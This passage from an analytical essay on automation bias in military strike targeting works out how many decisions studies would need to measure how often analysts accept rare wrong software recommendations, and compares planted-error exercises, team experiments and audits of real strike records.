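The machines in the drone, aircraft and Australian experiments were wrong half of the time, and an army is unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, a finding that fits the reliability paradox. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how readily people accept a wrong recommendation.

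These biases do not necessarily cancel out. An 11 per cent rate of following wrong advice among cadets could overestimate the rate for a skilled team with independent evidence, and underestimate it for a tired team whose software has been right for six months.

### Why rare errors are expensive to study

The obvious remedy is to test people with software that is seldom wrong. The difficulty is the number of decisions this takes.

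Suppose researchers want to know whether training reduces the share of wrong recommendations that analysts accept from 20 to 10 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting one if training does nothing. These two requirements give the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of wrong recommendations each group must see:

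(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196,

or about 200. Correct recommendations don't count towards this total, because nobody can accept a mistake that isn't there. The number of decisions per group is therefore 200 divided by the software's error rate.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 10,000 |
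| 0.5% | 40,000 |

At three minutes per decision, each of the two groups would need 500 hours to make 10,000 decisions. Giving each analyst 49 correct recommendations and then one wrong one would take just as many hours, because each group would need 200 analysts making 50 decisions each.

The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, but an analyst who misses one mistake is more likely to miss the next. If the correlation between one analyst's results is 0.1, the researchers must multiply the 196 by 1 + 0.1 × (m − 1), where m is the number of mistakes each analyst sees. With 100 decisions and two mistakes each, they need 108 analysts per group. With 500 decisions and ten mistakes each, they need only 38 per group, but those 38 must make 19,000 decisions in total. The longer version gives analysts time to grow used to reliable software, which is the reason for using a realistic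 error rate.

A study that looks only for large effects needs far fewer decisions. To detect a fall from 40 to 10 per cent, each group needs about 29 wrong recommendations, or 1,450 decisions if 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong. Such a study would probably miss a smaller improvement, which could still save many lives in a war with thousands of strikes.

### Designs that could narrow the gap

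Armed forces already run exercises in which headquarters staff plan strikes for days or weeks. Organisers could plant errors in the data, such as a drilling rig labelled as a launcher or a school that an old record lists as a barracks. They could then count how many errors the staff catch and see whether an analyst, a lawyer or the commander caught each one. The staff would use their own software and work with their usual colleagues and commander.

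An exercise with 20 errors planted among 1,000 recommendations has a realistic error rate of 2 per cent. If staff catch 15 of them, the true detection rate for similar errors could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent, so one exercise can reveal a serious weakness but can't show whether a new procedure reduced it. Ten exercises would supply the 200 errors needed for one group, though errors within an exercise won't be fully independent. Staff also know that an exercise kills nobody, and they may check more carefully if they suspect that errors have been planted. The organisers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

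Experiments on teams can test causes more directly. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to work alone, in a group that shares one file, or in a group whose members see different evidence, and add a lawyer to half of the groups. If the groups with different evidence caught more mistakes than the groups sharing one file, the evidence would explain the difference, not the number of people. Such an experiment would need many participants. With ten mistakes per team and the same correlation, each arrangement would need 38 teams, or 152 people in teams of four. A team formed for one afternoon also can't reproduce the deference that a junior analyst develops toward a colonel over a year.

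Only records of real strikes can show what people did when lives were at risk. Independent investigators could audit a random sample of strikes and check the software's logs to see how long staff had each file open, but they would need the rejected recommendations as well as the approved ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and staff approve five of the wrong ones and 930 of the correct ones. Someone who studied only the 935 approved strikes would find at most five mistakes, and could not tell whether the software had made only those five or staff had rejected 15 others. A random sample of 100 approved strikes would more likely than not include none of the five.

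Records have other limits. Investigators can't always reach the site of a strike, and a log showing that a file was open for 20 minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it. Outside organisations such as Airwars can count reported deaths, but they can't see what was on the reviewer's screen. A comparison of strikes with and without the software would also have the problem seen in Somalia, where the rules changed at nearly the same time.

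The records are still the best source of realistic errors for the other two designs. If investigators found that most wrong approvals came from outdated building entries, an army could plant 20 such entries in its next exercise and see who notices them.
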